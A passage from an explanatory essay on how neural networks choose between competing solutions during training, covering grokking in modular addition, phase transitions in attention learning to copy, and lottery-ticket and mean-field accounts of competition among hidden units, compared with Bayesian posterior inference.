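Networks that learn modular addition, or clock arithmetic, often show grokking, which means they generalize long after they fit the training data well. With a modulus of 53, for example, 30 + 40 = 17. A network can memorize the sums in its training set or learn a method that works for all sums.

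*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats memorization and generalization as two circuits within one network. A circuit is more efficient if it produces a given output with smaller weights. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, so the memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the generalizing circuit's efficiency stays the same. Above a critical training set size, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

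Adding weight decay of strength $\mu$ to the simple model reproduces the delay. The equation becomes

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}=a_i\,(4rc_i-2\mu),$$

where $c_i$ now measures efficiency, because it is the output per unit of squared weight. Let the memorizing solution have $c=1$ and a starting strength of 0.01, and let the generalizing one have $c=1.5$ and a starting strength of $10^{-8}$. With a target of 1 and $\mu=0.01$, the memorizing solution fits the data after about 2 units of time. By then the generalizing solution has a strength of only 0.00001.

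Weight decay keeps the residual from reaching zero. The residual settles at 0.005, where the memorizing solution neither grows nor shrinks. The generalizing solution is more efficient, so it still grows by about 1% per unit of time at that residual and takes over after roughly 1,000 units. Without weight decay, the residual would vanish and the generalizing solution would stay at 0.00001.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* tested some less obvious predictions on small Transformers. If a network that has already generalized continues training on a data set below the critical size, memorizing becomes more efficient than generalizing, so the network should stop generalizing. The researchers observed this "ungrokking", and the final test accuracy didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. The simple model gives the same result, because $\mu$ affects how fast one solution takes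 over but not which one does. Near the critical size, the researchers also observed "semi-grokking", in which a network improves late and only partly.

The competition between hypotheses during training has a limited Bayesian interpretation. Weight decay acts as a Gaussian prior, so it moves the network towards the posterior's highest point, which is not necessarily in the region with the most total probability.

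Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, compare solutions by their total posterior probability. When two solutions fit equally well, the free energy formula favors the one with the smaller $\lambda$. With 2,000 examples, a difference of 10 in $\lambda$ changes the odds by a factor of about $10^{33}$. The researchers trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53, from 100 random seeds, and estimated $\lambda$ from the training data alone. The estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums improved. Training accuracy barely changed during this period, so the networks seem to have moved from a region with less posterior mass to one with more.

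These measurements are better evidence than the exact formulas in the same paper. The formulas for memorizing and generalizing solutions aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing formula freezes the first layer and counts only changes to the output weights. For a network with 1,024 hidden units, it gives a $\lambda$ of at most 27,136, while the formula for a typical generalizing solution gives 80,896. These values would reverse the claimed order if taken literally. Cullen and colleagues note that a generalizing network with fewer distinct hidden units would have a smaller $\lambda$. It would need fewer than 344 distinct units to get below 27,136.

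Total curvature followed $\lambda$ closely until the network had generalized. After that, $\lambda$ kept falling while the curvature rose. The late solutions were therefore sharper as measured by curvature, the usual measure, but simpler as measured by $\lambda$, which governs posterior mass.

Cullen and colleagues distinguish which solution the posterior prefers from when training moves to it. Their theory addresses the first question, and they acknowledge that a complete theoretical link to SGD is still missing. Weight decay could cause the move, as it does in the simple model, even if posterior mass had no influence on training.

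*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* measures volume more directly, using a version of the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how much volume Transformers have at each combination of training loss and test accuracy on three modular arithmetic tasks. Generalizing solutions had a strong advantage in volume. An optimizer built from the same algorithm generalized without the usual delay and found solutions with large weights. Small weights are therefore not necessary for generalization on these tasks, although weight decay could still drive the change from memorization to generalization in ordinary runs.

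If generalizing solutions have most of the volume, the delay in grokking is evidence against posterior sampling. A posterior sample would usually generalize as soon as it fitted the data, but a grokking network first reaches a much less probable solution and stays there for most of the run. Mingard and colleagues stopped each of their million runs at the first perfect fit. On a grokking task, stopping there would select memorizing networks, and their distribution would probably not match the posterior.

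Grokking also gives the best evidence that one network can hold two competing solutions at once. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* cites work by Nanda and colleagues, who identified the generalizing circuit for modular addition and found that it kept getting stronger long after training accuracy was perfect. The relative strength of the memorizing and generalizing circuits changes during training because they need different amounts of weight, not because of new evidence, since the training data stay the same.

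### Learning to copy

*Phase Transitions in Attention* allows a more precise comparison, because its Bayesian theory predicts how many training sequences a network needs before it changes strategy. The network must output the token before the current one, in sequences of 25 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of five. The theory averages over the weights and describes the attention pattern as a mixture of two strategies. In one, the network attends to all positions equally, and in the other it attends only to the previous position and copies that token.

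With softmax attention, the standard form, the posterior has one peak for equal attention and another for copying. The equal-attention peak is higher below about 300 training sequences, and the copying peak is higher above that. The most probable pattern therefore changes abruptly, as in the example of the two regions. With linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax function, the posterior changes more gradually. As the number of sequences grows, the network first starts to use all positions equally, and then copying becomes stronger.

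The researchers trained ten networks with the Adam optimizer at each data set size, and the results closely followed the theory for both forms of attention. They excluded runs that got stuck in poor minima, but this affected only linear attention, because every softmax run reached the best minimum. The agreement for softmax attention is therefore stronger evidence that training can find the solution the posterior prefers. They also ran Langevin samplers, but started them from the Adam-trained networks, so the agreement between the two methods isn't independent evidence.

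The theory takes the long-time limit before the zero-noise limit, and noiseless training does the reverse. This order matters when a barrier separates two solutions. A Langevin sampler's escape time contains the factor $e^{h/T}$, where $h$ is the barrier height and $T$ is the temperature. For $h=0.1$, this factor is about 22,000 at $T=0.01$ and about $10^{43}$ at $T=0.001$. A run of any fixed length will therefore almost certainly fail to cross the barrier if the temperature is low enough.

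Each network in these experiments trained from scratch on its full data set, so the experiments don't show what would happen to a network that had settled on equal attention with 200 sequences and then received 200 more. The posterior would then favor copying, but noiseless training would switch to copying only if the extra data removed the barrier between the two strategies.

Copying is the first stage of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Induction heads perform a form of in-context learning, in which a model uses patterns in its input without changing its weights. Given the sequence A B A B A, a model that only counts tokens would assign A a probability of 60%, while a model that uses what followed A earlier would predict B.

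*Phase Transitions in Attention* describes earlier experiments in which two-layer Transformers learned these strategies in order, first ignoring the context, then using the frequencies of single tokens, and finally using pairs. The theory for linear attention predicts a similar order as the amount of data grows, and the paper presenting it says the results echo the earlier findings. But comparing more training steps to more data is still an analogy, as it is for the polygons. The earlier experiments show one strategy replacing another. To show that a network weighs strategies as a Bayesian would, an experiment would have to vary the evidence for each one and find that its influence changes by the amount Bayes' theorem requires.

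### Does a wide network try many candidates in parallel?

One popular explanation for the success of large networks is that they contain many candidate solutions from the start and training picks out the good ones. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019, seems to support this. They trained a network, removed the connections with the smallest weights, and returned the remaining weights to their initial values. When they trained this smaller network alone, it performed about as well as the full one. They called such subnetworks "winning tickets".

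In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) distinguishes the lottery ticket hypothesis from the lottery ticket conjecture. The hypothesis is that a randomly initialized network already contains a small subnetwork that can learn the task from its original starting weights. Experiments have found such subnetworks in many architectures, and Pinson cites a proof that they exist. The conjecture is that gradient descent on the full network works by selecting these subnetworks. Much less evidence supports the conjecture, and Pinson tries to explain how the selection could work.

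Pinson analyzes networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. Let $a$ be the size of a hidden unit's incoming weights multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. Early in training, under simplifying assumptions, it follows

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\eta\,\|\gamma\|\cos(\delta)\,a,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ is a learning signal that depends on the remaining errors, and $\delta$ is the angle between the unit's incoming weights and the direction that would reduce those errors fastest. As in the simple model, growth is proportional to current size, shared error and alignment. If one unit has a cosine of 0.9 and another has 0.6, the second grows only about 22-fold while the first grows 100-fold. The larger unit then reduces the error, which slows the growth of both.

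In an experiment with 200 small photographs and 250 hidden units, the units' alignment at the start mostly predicted how large they would become. With very small starting weights, many units ended up pointing in nearly the same direction. Pinson could merge these duplicates and reduce the network to 150 units, which increased the loss by only 0.1%. With starting weights of a more usual size, Pinson could no longer merge units without affecting the loss, and the exponential pattern was less clear. The pattern was even weaker with 2,000 photographs.

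In Pinson's theory, units compete when they are learning nearly the same thing. Units that respond to different examples or favor different classes belong to different groups and grow at different speeds. The winners are the best placed of many similar units, and solving the task requires winners from several groups. No single unit is a complete hypothesis about the data. Pinson also notes that units can catch up later, when the errors change and a different direction becomes useful.

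A true posterior can show similar competition between units. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) studied two-layer networks trained with Langevin noise, which in theory samples the posterior. Its formula for the posterior contains a term for every pair of hidden units. This term lowers the probability of two units responding to the same inputs and pushing the output the same way, because together they can overshoot the target. With enough data, a few units became strongly aligned with the task and most stayed close to their starting state. A few dominant units could therefore come from either posterior sampling or an early race, so finding them in a network doesn't show which one produced it.

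Göring and colleagues first approximated the posterior by having each unit respond only to the average effect of the others. This approximation predicted roughly when the network would start to learn useful features, but greatly underestimated how well the network would then generalize. It left out a process in which a small initial preference for the relevant inputs reinforces itself. When they allowed the prior's variance to adapt separately for each input, the theory closely matched the trained networks.

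The linearized theory of very wide networks gives almost the opposite picture. Under the usual scaling, each hidden unit changes so little that none of them wins. In the simple model, this corresponds to using $w_i$ instead of $w_i^2$ as the strength, so that

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=r\,c_i.$$

A hypothesis's growth no longer depends on its current strength. Two hypotheses that contribute 1 and 0.5 and start from zero end with strengths of 0.8 and 0.4, a ratio of 2, compared with as much as 100 in the multiplicative model. Göring and colleagues show that in the infinite-width limit of their posterior, too, the hidden units keep their prior distribution and learn no new features.

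In this linear setting, a single run can produce an exact Bayesian average. In the earlier model with two weights that must sum to 2, training from zero ends at $(1,1)$ and predicts 1 for the new input $(1,0)$. This is the posterior's average prediction when each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. A very wide network trained on squared error behaves the same way if its output starts at zero. Its prediction is the posterior average under the network's own prior if only the last layer trains, or under the prior whose covariance is the neural tangent kernel if all layers train.

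The average of many linear functions is itself a linear function, and gradient descent converges directly to it without testing each hypothesis separately. The run gives only the average prediction, not the posterior's spread. This proof no longer applies once the hidden features change substantially.

An ordinary training step computes the error of the whole network and the effect of a small change in each weight while the others stay fixed. It doesn't measure how well each subnetwork would do alone, so parallel search is less powerful than the number of subnetworks might suggest, even though a layer of 250 units has about $10^{75}$ subsets. A subnetwork's weights don't get a larger update because it could solve the task by itself, and they get no training signal at all if the rest of the network already fits the data. Bayesian inference, by contrast, scores every hypothesis by its own fit,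 whether or not another hypothesis fits equally well.
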